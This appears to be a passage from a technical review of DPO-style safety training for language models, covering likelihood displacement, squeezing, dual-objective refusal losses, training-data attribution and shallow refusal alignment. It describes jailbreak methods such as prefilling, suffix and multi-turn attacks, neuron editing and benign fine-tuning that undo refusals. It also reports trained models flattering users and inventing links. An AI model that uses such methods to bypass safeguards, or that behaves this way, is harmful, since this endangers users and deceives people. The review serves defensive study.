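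### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chatbots refuse more unsafe requests. Each chatbot wrote two answers to every request in the SORRY-Bench collection. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal always ranked above a compliant answer. If both answers were the same kind, a reward model chose between them.

After DPO, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts the models had not seen. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop, because the training was not meant to preserve helpfulness. The reward model's preferences do not explain it either, because choosing at random between answers of the same kind gave similar results.

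The problem came from pairs in which both answers were refusals. These made up more than 70% of the pairs, because the chatbots already refused most of the requests. Training on such a pair pushes down one refusal in favour of another, which is similar to preferring "No" to "Never".

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from their analysis, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. For each answer, the program adds up the model's hidden states at every position, then computes

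score = (preferred sum · rejected sum) − (preferred sum · preferred sum)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the preferred sum is (3, 1) and the rejected sum is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If the rejected sum is (−1, 2) instead, the score is −1 − 10 = −11. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, so the first pair is riskier.

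The score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues took five sets of 512 pairs, each at a different score level, from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained on each set separately. The higher the score, the more the preferred answers' log-probabilities fell, except in the lowest-scoring set, where they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

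For the refusal experiment, the researchers adjusted the score for answer length and kept only the 5% of pairs that scored lowest. Training on these pairs with DPO raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also raised them, but when more were kept, refusal rates fell again. Most of the highest-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two compliant answers, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit just by leaving out such pairs.

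Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved models' general abilities, which suggests that displacement in those cases is usually benign, unlike in this experiment. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) links displacement to a few outlier tokens, which may help explain why a model's writing can improve while the preferred answers become less likely.

### The squeezing effect

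Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another unintended effect, which they call squeezing and which does not require the answers to be similar. When training pushes down an answer that was already unlikely, most of the probability that moves goes to the model's most likely output, and other good answers become less likely.

A single token position is enough to show it. Lowering a token's log-probability by one full gradient step lowers its logit by one minus its probability and raises every other logit by that other token's own probability. The table applies this step to an unlikely rejected token and to a likely one:

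| | Favourite token | Good alternative | Another token | Rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely rejected token, before | 80% | 15% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| After one step | 89% | 8.7% | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| Likely rejected token, before | 40% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| After one step | 59% | 8.0% | 2.5% | 30% |

In the first case, the rejected token had a probability of only 0.1%, so almost all of the favourite's gain of nearly nine percentage points came from the harmless alternatives. In the second case, the rejected token's probability fell by enough that the good alternative also gained slightly.

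Unlikelihood training would have little effect in the first case, but DPO's push does not weaken just because a token is rare. If the preferred and rejected tokens were alternatives at the same position, DPO's two pushes on every other logit would cancel out. In longer answers, they stop cancelling after the first word that differs, because the model's predictions are then based on two different texts.

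Ren and Sutherland tested this on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs at a time. They tracked the log-probabilities of the paired answers, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated text. All of these fell during DPO. The probability moved to the tokens the model rated most likely at each position, whose total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers more slowly, from −130 to −90. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a model with so much probability on its top tokens may start repeating stock phrases, which could explain some of the repetitive text that language models write.

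Later work has reproduced the effect. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter model. They found that the log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.9 and that of rejected answers by 26.4, while that of the model's top choices rose by 5.9. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same "rich-get-richer" pattern when reinforcement learning penalizes wrong tokens, and warns that it stops a model from exploring different lines of reasoning.

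The effect of squeezing on safety should depend on the reply the model is already most likely to give to a harmful request. If that reply is a refusal, squeezing would make refusals more likely, but if it is a compliant answer, squeezing could make compliance more likely, even though no training pair rewards it.

### Keeping the preferred answer likely

The simplest remedy is to add a likelihood term, the cross-entropy loss on the preferred answer multiplied by a weight. In the numerical example at the start, the DPO loss fell by 0.45 while the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 5. With a weight of 0.1, the likelihood term would rise by 0.5, so the total loss would rise and training would no longer favour this outcome. A weight of 0.05 would be too small, because the term would rise by only 0.25 and the total loss would still fall.

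Razin and colleagues tried such a term in the refusal experiment. It prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised the refusal rates more. That may be because the likelihood term keeps up the probability of the particular refusals in the data, while the tied pairs still lower the probability of similar ones.

Filtering also has a drawback, since that experiment discarded at least 85% of the pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and keeps them in a curriculum, which controls when the model sees each example. On UltraFeedback, this gave better results than DPO with a likelihood term, but that dataset is general, so the result does not show that pairs of near-identical refusals are safe to keep.

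Another remedy is to draw the pairs from the model being trained. A model rarely generates answers that it assigns a very low probability, so pushing one of its own answers down should cause less squeezing. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a reason such pairs often work better than a fixed dataset. Using them can take a lot of labor or computation, because a person or an automated judge has to assess new answers throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that takes less work, in which developers generate one batch of answers before training and mix it with existing data.

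Fresh pairs do not prevent displacement, though. The two chatbots that lost their refusals had written all their own training answers, and because they mostly refused, most of their pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO on answers written by various other models and labelled by people caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. The two answers in a pair therefore need to differ from each other as well as be likely under the current model, and a model that already behaves well may not produce many such pairs.

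Ren and Sutherland's own remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when the downward push begins. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an ordinary DPO model in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. Mouiche and Bahi got less encouraging results when they tried the remedy alongside others. The table shows how far average log-probabilities moved in their 410-million-parameter model:

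| Method | Margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Fine-tuning on both answers, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Fine-tuning on both answers reduced the damage to unrelated text but did not help the preferred answers. A further drawback for safety training is that the developer would first have to teach the model to give the harmful answers.

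Cal-DPO pulls the scores of the answers towards fixed targets, so the margin cannot keep growing. Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected answer's score by a gate that falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. In one version, the gate is σ(50 × (s − 0.1)), where s is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2 but 0.08 when s is 0.05, so training largely stops pushing down an answer that the model would hardly ever give. Mouiche and Bahi report that gating also helped models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used general preference data, so its effect on refusals is still unknown.

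Plain DPO produced by far the widest margin in this table, but it also sharply lowered the probability of everything except the model's most likely answers. The margin is therefore a poor measure of how well training went. Removing the downward push altogether could still be a mistake, because *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found signs that pushing rejected answers down contributes to DPO's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar prompts.

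### Separate terms for refusal and harm

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, stop using the gap altogether. They object that DPO eases off once the harmful answer is far enough behind, even if the refusal is still unlikely. Their method, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), adds up two losses:

refusal term = −log p(refusal)

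harm term = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(p(harmful) / p_ref(harmful)))

The refusal term is ordinary cross-entropy, but the program places the first few words of a harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learns to stop even after it has begun to comply. The harm term lowers the harmful answer's log-probability, with a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

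Zhao, Cai and colleagues set β to 0.5, so DOOR's harm term starts at 2.77, and it can never go below zero. If the preferred answer in the numerical case were a refusal, the fall in its log-probability from −10 to −15 would raise the refusal term by 5. Eliminating the harmful answer entirely would lower the harm term by only 2.77, so DOOR's total loss would rise, whereas DPO's loss falls in the same case.

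A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing each token's probability under a model already trained for safety, for instance with DPO, to its probability under the reference model. At the setting used in the tests, a token that is 32 times as likely under the safer model as under the reference model gets double weight.

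The table shows how often attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded and how often the model refused the harmless questions in XSTest. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. A suffix attack adds text found by an automatic search, and a multi-turn attack leads up to the harmful request over several messages.

| Training | Prefilling | Suffix | Multi-turn | XSTest refusals |
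|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chatbot | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Refusal term only | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

All four trained models had been trained to refuse after a harmful opening. The refusal term alone accounted for most of DOOR's advantage over DPO against prefilling, while the harm term made more difference against suffixes. Zhao, Cai and colleagues also found that a refusal after a harmful opening was less probable in the DPO model than in the untrained one, another case of likelihood displacement.

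None of these methods did much against multi-turn attacks. Such attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against a public version of Llama with circuit breakers, the defence that redirects harmful hidden states. For Gemma 2 2B, DOOR did worse than DPO, with success rates of 52.5% and 44.6%, although W-DOOR lowered the rate to 34.7%. W-DOOR refused more harmless questions than DOOR did. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suspect that some of the "harmful" openings in the training data were too short to contain any harm, so the model learned to refuse after innocent words.

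### Lessons hidden in the pairs

Training can shift probability exactly as the preference pairs direct and still produce a model that nobody wanted. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. After ordinary fine-tuning, up to 45% of its responses to harmful prompts were of high or medium quality. After DPO, the model was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and still refused all the harmful ones, but 94% to 95% of its refusals were of low quality. The pairs rewarded refusing over complying but did not reward fluent Hausa.

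Large preference datasets can also contain pairs that reward the wrong answer. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined such a case in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). After DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

To find the cause, the researchers collected 150 requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. They computed the average difference in internal activations between the refusals and the compliant replies. Then they ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched this average difference. The top-ranked pairs contained requests for explicit or demeaning content, with a preferred answer that complied and a rejected one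 that refused.

The researchers confirmed the link by retraining on altered data. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. The answers in the dataset came from twenty language models, and leaving out those from the four worst models reduced harmful replies by 84%. Most of this regression therefore seems to come from the content of the pairs rather than from likelihood displacement.

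In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a larger Goodfire study published in June, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects before training. They worked mainly with Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's hidden states down into features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They predicted that groups of features more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones would become more common in the trained model's output. These predictions explained 90% of the variation in what DPO changed, and 58% for behaviour tied to a particular kind of prompt.

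Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, which built Dolci, published its own account of the work on September 9, 2026. It confirms that preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers could trace part of this to individual examples because Ai2 publishes every preferred and rejected answer, along with the models from each stage of training. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes several traits that the pairs taught by accident:

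- **Compliance in fiction.** In one pair, the user sets up an imaginary world without ethics and asks the model to find a drug dealer. The preferred answer plays along. After DPO, a model that used to refuse did its best to explain an illegal gun modification for a supposed thriller.
- **Invented links.** The model added many more web links to answers on sensitive subjects, and nearly all of them were made up.
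- **Flattery about physics.** It praised users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics, although its flattery in general hardly changed.
- **Odd fan fiction.** It eagerly wrote stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Some pairs had preferred such stories to a polite refusal.

A developer would test for the first of these but would be unlikely to test for the last. Even tests for the first can miss it. *Olmo 3* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's safety score on the developers' own tests rose by half a point during DPO. Bhalla and colleagues used different tests and found that DPO reduced refusals of harmful requests across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, so part of the change was a general shift towards compliance. *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, a separate study of Olmo 3 7B, also found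 that fine-tuning made the model safer and DPO made it less safe.

Correcting these traits proved harder than finding them. The most reliable method for restoring refusals was reward shaping, which scores how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept and subtracts that score from the answer's reward. This kept most of DPO's general gains. The best corrections lowered the average levels of flattery about physics, odd fan fiction, invented links and a tendency to recognize test questions, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. Invented links still did not return to their level before DPO.

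The fan fiction persisted after the researchers removed the matching pairs, and they found a much larger group of similar stories in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage. Removing examples may therefore fail if the model has learned the same trait elsewhere. *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* reports a similar problem with ordinary fine-tuning on data for Olmo 3. Many behaviours came back even when the model trained on only a narrow slice of the data, such as programming examples. Refusal was the main exception and responded much better to filtering.

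## Does the harmful ability disappear, or is it only suppressed?

After contrastive training, a model may give almost no harmful replies to the prompts its developers try. It may have lost the ability to write such replies, or still have it and rarely use it. Most of the evidence since 2024 suggests that the ability is only suppressed.

### What would tell the two apart?

Test scores alone cannot show whether the harmful ability is gone or only suppressed. Suppose a model gives no harmful reply to 1,000 test prompts. If users' prompts resembled the test prompts, one could be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful replies was below 0.3%, but this calculation does not apply to different kinds of prompts. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the formal point that any finite set of test results fits many hypotheses about a complex model, including some that agree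 on every test and differ everywhere else.

A better test of whether a harmful ability remains is how large a change it takes to make the harmful text likely, not whether the text's probability is exactly zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls most safety training "support-preserving", because it makes harmful outputs less likely but leaves them possible. This is true of any model that uses a softmax, so it is little evidence that the ability remains. Even a network with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives every 100-token set of bomb-making instructions a probability of about one in 10^470, which nobody would call an ability to write them.

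To test whether a model still has the harmful ability, researchers can alter a few of its internal parts, force it to begin its answer in a certain way, or retrain it and measure how much training it needs to recover the ability, as Rathi and Radford did with medical knowledge. If harmful text returns after a change that supplied no harmful information, the model must already have had the ability.

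Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, started from versions of three open chatbots without the built-in safety guardrails. These versions gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of the requests in three test sets, while the original releases rarely did. The original chatbots evidently had most of what they needed to answer these requests.

### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

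*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. The model has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. Each neuron has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The dot product of the key and the hidden state determines how active the neuron is. The neuron then multiplies its value by this activation and adds the result to the hidden state, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

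The researchers located toxicity in four steps:

1. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's final hidden states. It was 94% accurate, and its weights define a direction associated with toxicity.
2. They found the 128 neurons whose values pointed most nearly in that direction.
3. They checked which tokens these values promote. One neuron promoted mostly swear words, and another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".
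4. They subtracted one neuron's value from the final hidden state while the model wrote. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245.

They then applied DPO with pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Toxicity fell to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Yet the weights hardly changed. Each set of weights, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO.

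Training had made those neurons less active. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden state, away from the toxic neurons' keys. For example, if a toxic neuron's key is (1, 1) and the hidden state is (2, −1), their dot product is 1. If training shifts the hidden state to (1.5, −1.4), the dot product falls to 0.1, and the neuron, though itself unchanged, adds about a tenth as much of its value as before.

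Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic mechanism without removing it. To check this, they made seven of the toxic neurons more sensitive by enlarging their keys. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and perplexity did not rise. This is better evidence that the mechanism remained than the similarity of the weights before and after DPO, since tiny changes in weights can have large effects, as they did in DPO.

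However, the experiment's design favoured a clear result. The researchers generated the toxic half of each training pair by steering GPT-2 with their own probe, so DPO trained the model against the same direction they later examined. Li and colleagues still took the finding as a reason to try adding 4chan posts to pretraining. They reasoned that if later training leaves the toxic mechanism in place, a developer might as well give the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity.

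### Many small shifts instead of a few neurons

Later work confirmed that DPO barely changes the weights but revised the explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They ran each original model while holding certain neurons at their average post-DPO activations. If DPO worked mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, changing those neurons alone should have produced most of the reduction in toxicity.

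| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | All neurons that became less toxic changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, but only 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. Neurons whose values point towards toxicity tended to become less active, and neurons whose values point away from it tended to become more active. Yang, Sondej and colleagues sort these neurons into four groups, based on which way their values point and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO.

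The last column of the table shows that these groups together match or nearly match DPO. This is partly to be expected, because the groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, just over half of all neurons. The other neurons contributed slightly more to toxicity after DPO than before, so the drop in toxicity is the net result of many opposing changes.

The difference between a toxic model and a milder one seems to be small. Without any training, the researchers changed the activations of 55% of Mistral's neurons by 1% each, and toxicity fell to 0.125, lower than with DPO, though the text overlapped slightly less with human writing. They conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. They did not test whether small disruptions restore toxicity, so the second claim is a prediction.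 Lee and colleagues' seven-neuron reversal may also be harder to repeat in Llama or Gemma, where the toxic neurons contributed much less to DPO's effect.

Refusing harmful requests appears to depend on fewer neurons than avoiding abusive language does. According to Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, several studies of released chatbots found that a few thousand neurons are central to refusals. Disabling these neurons makes the chatbots comply with harmful requests but hardly affects their general abilities.

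To fix this, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually disable the most important of these neurons while training the model on preference pairs, so that other parts of the network have to take over. In tests on four models, attackers had little success even when they disabled three times as many neurons as they needed to in the original model. For some attacks, success rates fell by up to 90%. This training makes the refusals much harder to switch off, but it does not aim to remove the model's knowledge of the subjects it refuses to discuss.

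### The first few words of an answer

Safety training also affects the start of an answer more than the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their chatbot versions on 330 harmful instructions. The Llama chatbot began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, its predictions differed from the original model's mainly over the first few tokens.

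Starting a model's answer with the opening words of a refusal can prevent most harmful answers. The original Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary pretraining how a refusal continues.

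When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chatbot produced harmful content 42% of the time, rising to 57% with 40 tokens. The chance of a whole harmful answer is the chance of its opening multiplied by the chance of the rest given that opening. If training cuts the chance of the opening from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the chance of the rest at 0.9, the chance of the whole answer falls from 0.45 to 0.00009. But someone who supplies the opening still gets the rest 90% of the time.

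DPO's loss does not prevent this shortcut. Lowering the probability of one token from 0.5 to 0.00001 widens the margin by 10.8. With β at 0.1, that alone reduces the loss on a pair from 0.69 to 0.29, even if every later token of the harmful answer stays as likely.

The Llama 2 chatbot's safety comes from reinforcement learning, so whether DPO takes the shortcut is a separate question. Kumar and colleagues measured how far into an answer DPO's effect extends, using unsafe answers to prompts like those in its training data. The effect went well beyond the opening. Between the 20th and the 100th token, DPO had lowered the average log-probability per token by 3.3, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. The same kind of attack still succeeded against the three DPO models 34% to 60% of the time, down from 82% to 89% before training.

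Kumar and colleagues got a deeper effect from the same pairs by presenting them differently. They sorted the pairs by whether the untrained model's own answer was closer to the safe or the unsafe one, then trained in three stages from easy to hard. After each stage, the current model became the new reference model. Log-probability over the same stretch fell further, by an average of 9.0, and the attack succeeded 15% to 29% of the time. Part of the reason may be that DPO's updates weaken as the margin grows, and each new reference model makes them strong again.

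Qi and colleagues deepened the effect by training the Llama chatbot on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, an idea that DOOR's refusal term also uses. When an attacker supplied 40 harmful tokens, the success rate fell from 57% to 4.5%, but attacks using adversarial suffixes still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The chatbot's win rate on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

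### Why an answer continues as it began

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute the shallowness to a general property of language models, which they call autoregressive consistency. Text usually continues in the direction it has taken, so a model that has started a refusal is likely to continue refusing, and one that has started a recipe is likely to continue the recipe.

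Researchers tested two models without safety training, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, they recorded the probability the model gave to each token of the answer. In both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off.

During training, the push on a token's logit is one minus the token's probability, so it shrinks as the token becomes more predictable. The later words of a refusal or a harmful answer are more predictable than the words that decide which kind of answer follows, so they get weaker pushes.

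Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for models that become almost certain of each later token. Real models do not become that certain. The researchers describe probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language, and at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum. So consistency can explain why later tokens receive less training, but not why they would receive almost none.

Their account also predicts that protecting the beginning of an answer is not enough. In their tests, inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal could make the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusal. The attacker must control the model's partial answer, which users of ordinary chatbots can't do. As a defence, the researchers tried several insertions for each training example, picked the one most likely to lead to harm, and trained the model to return to its refusal after it.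 This made the model more resistant to such insertions.

A model can keep writing a harmful answer even when its hidden states contain information about the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful answers became easier to detect from a model's hidden states as the answers grew longer. The signal was clear mainly when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and was much weaker at the words of the answer itself. Training that makes better use of this signal could help a model stop partway, but the model would still be able to write the harmful answer.

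### When later training brings it back

Further fine-tuning can restore behaviour that safety training had suppressed. Qi and colleagues found that training on harmful answers raised the rate of harmful responses from under 2% to over 80% in both chatbots they tested. The predictions for the first few tokens changed most, which fits the idea that much of the protection depends on those tokens.

This result alone leaves some doubt that the ability survived, because harmful examples could also teach a model something new. Training on harmless data gives clearer evidence. After the Llama chatbot was trained to summarize everyday conversations, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%. Neither task teaches a model how to commit crimes, so the harmful answers must have drawn on what it already knew. The same training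 hardly changed the Gemma chatbot, so the effect varies a good deal between models.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can limit the damage. Qi and colleagues used a loss that restrains changes to the first five tokens, which kept the rate of harmful answers at 3.2% after fine-tuning on either harmless task and below 5% after fine-tuning on harmful answers, with little loss of performance on the tasks. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without this loss. For released models, whether the model ever learned the harmful material matters more, which is an argument for filtering that material out before pretraining.

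### Is there always a prompt that works?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that making a behaviour rare can never fully protect a model against hostile prompts. They treat the model as a mixture of two writers:

p(text) = α × p_bad(text) + (1 − α) × p_good(text)

The bad writer behaves badly after every prompt, and α is its share of the mixture before anyone has typed anything. A prompt then works as evidence about which of the two is writing. If a user enters sentences typical of the bad writer, each one raises the log-odds of the bad writer by an average of at least β. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) After n such sentences, the log-odds are roughly

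log(α / (1 − α)) + β × n

Suppose α is two in a billion, so that log(1/α) is about 20, and β is 5. Both values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. After four sentences, the two writers are equally likely, and after five the odds are about 148 to 1 in favour of the bad one. The theorem says that a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad writer's, on a scale from −1 to +1. With ε at 0.1, that is 4.7 sentences. Because the formula contains the logarithm of α, more suppression helps only slowly. Making the bad writer a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences.

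Researchers fine-tuned a copy of the Llama 2 13B chatbot to be disagreeable, then prompted the original with sentences from the copy. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to the length the theory predicted. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

The theorem's proof assumes that the bad writer stays bad whatever the prompt, and that each further sentence gives more evidence of which of the two writers is writing. People sometimes leave out these conditions and summarize the theorem as saying that any behaviour with nonzero probability can be brought out by some prompt. Wolf and colleagues call the mixture "one analyzable choice" among possible models of a chatbot.

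A well-trained chatbot might not meet these conditions. Suppose training has taught it that abusive users are common and that it should stay polite. An abusive prompt is then no evidence that the bad writer is answering, so β could be close to zero, and the formula would no longer give a usable length. Training on conversations with hostile users moves a chatbot closer to this state. Published jailbreaks show that existing chatbots have not reached it, but they do not show that every possible chatbot must fail to.

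The theorem also assumes that the prompt fits within the model's input limit and that nothing else, such as a method that adjusts the model's hidden states, intervenes while it writes. The theorem concerns how a model behaves rather than what it knows. A prompt might bring a model to write a confident recipe for a poison, but the recipe will probably be wrong if the model never learned the chemistry. This distinction hardly matters for the traits measured in the experiments, such as disagreeableness.

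Wolf and colleagues' estimate of β was about five times as high for the chatbot as for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from the model's other behaviour, so that fewer sentences are needed to prompt it.

### Harm that the training pairs barely covered

Even without an attacker, users will make requests that no training pair resembles. Kumar and colleagues tested how well DPO's effect carries over to such requests. Their training pairs came from two public datasets that needed heavy cleaning; in one, 82% of the answers labeled as preferred were unsafe. After DPO on the cleaned pairs, the three models gave harmful responses to an average of 23.5% of the requests in three unfamiliar test sets, down from about 85%.

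The models gave harmful responses more often for kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. The rate was 29.7% for kinds that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, compared with 16.5% for the more common kinds. Some of this gap could arise because certain subjects are harder to learn to refuse. Even for the rare kinds, the rate was far below the average for untreated models, so much of the suppression carried over to them.

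Training in stages on the same pairs lowered the rate of harmful responses to 7.5% for the thinly covered kinds and 4.4% for the better covered ones, so training can still protect a model where coverage is poor. The thinly covered kinds were still about 1.7 times as likely to get a harmful response. In a smaller comparison of Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary DPO protected the larger models less well, while staged training worked about equally well at every size. That comparison used only one training run per model.

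Methods that simulate attacks by disturbing a model's hidden states, then train it to refuse anyway, have a related weakness. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that these methods usually aim at a fixed set of harmful answers, so training covers only a few kinds of failure. Real attacks also use role-play, computer code and other languages. The paper's method searches for several disturbances at once and rewards them for changing the model's behaviour in different ways. The researchers report that this makes models more resistant to a range of attacks without excessive refusals.

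*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) found a similar limit in another kind of training. Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test, but not their results on separate audits. By contrast, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. The paper did not test contrastive losses, so it cannot show that DPO would fail in the same way. But it does mean that a developer who tests a model only on prompts resembling its training pairs could mistake a narrow improvement for a general one.
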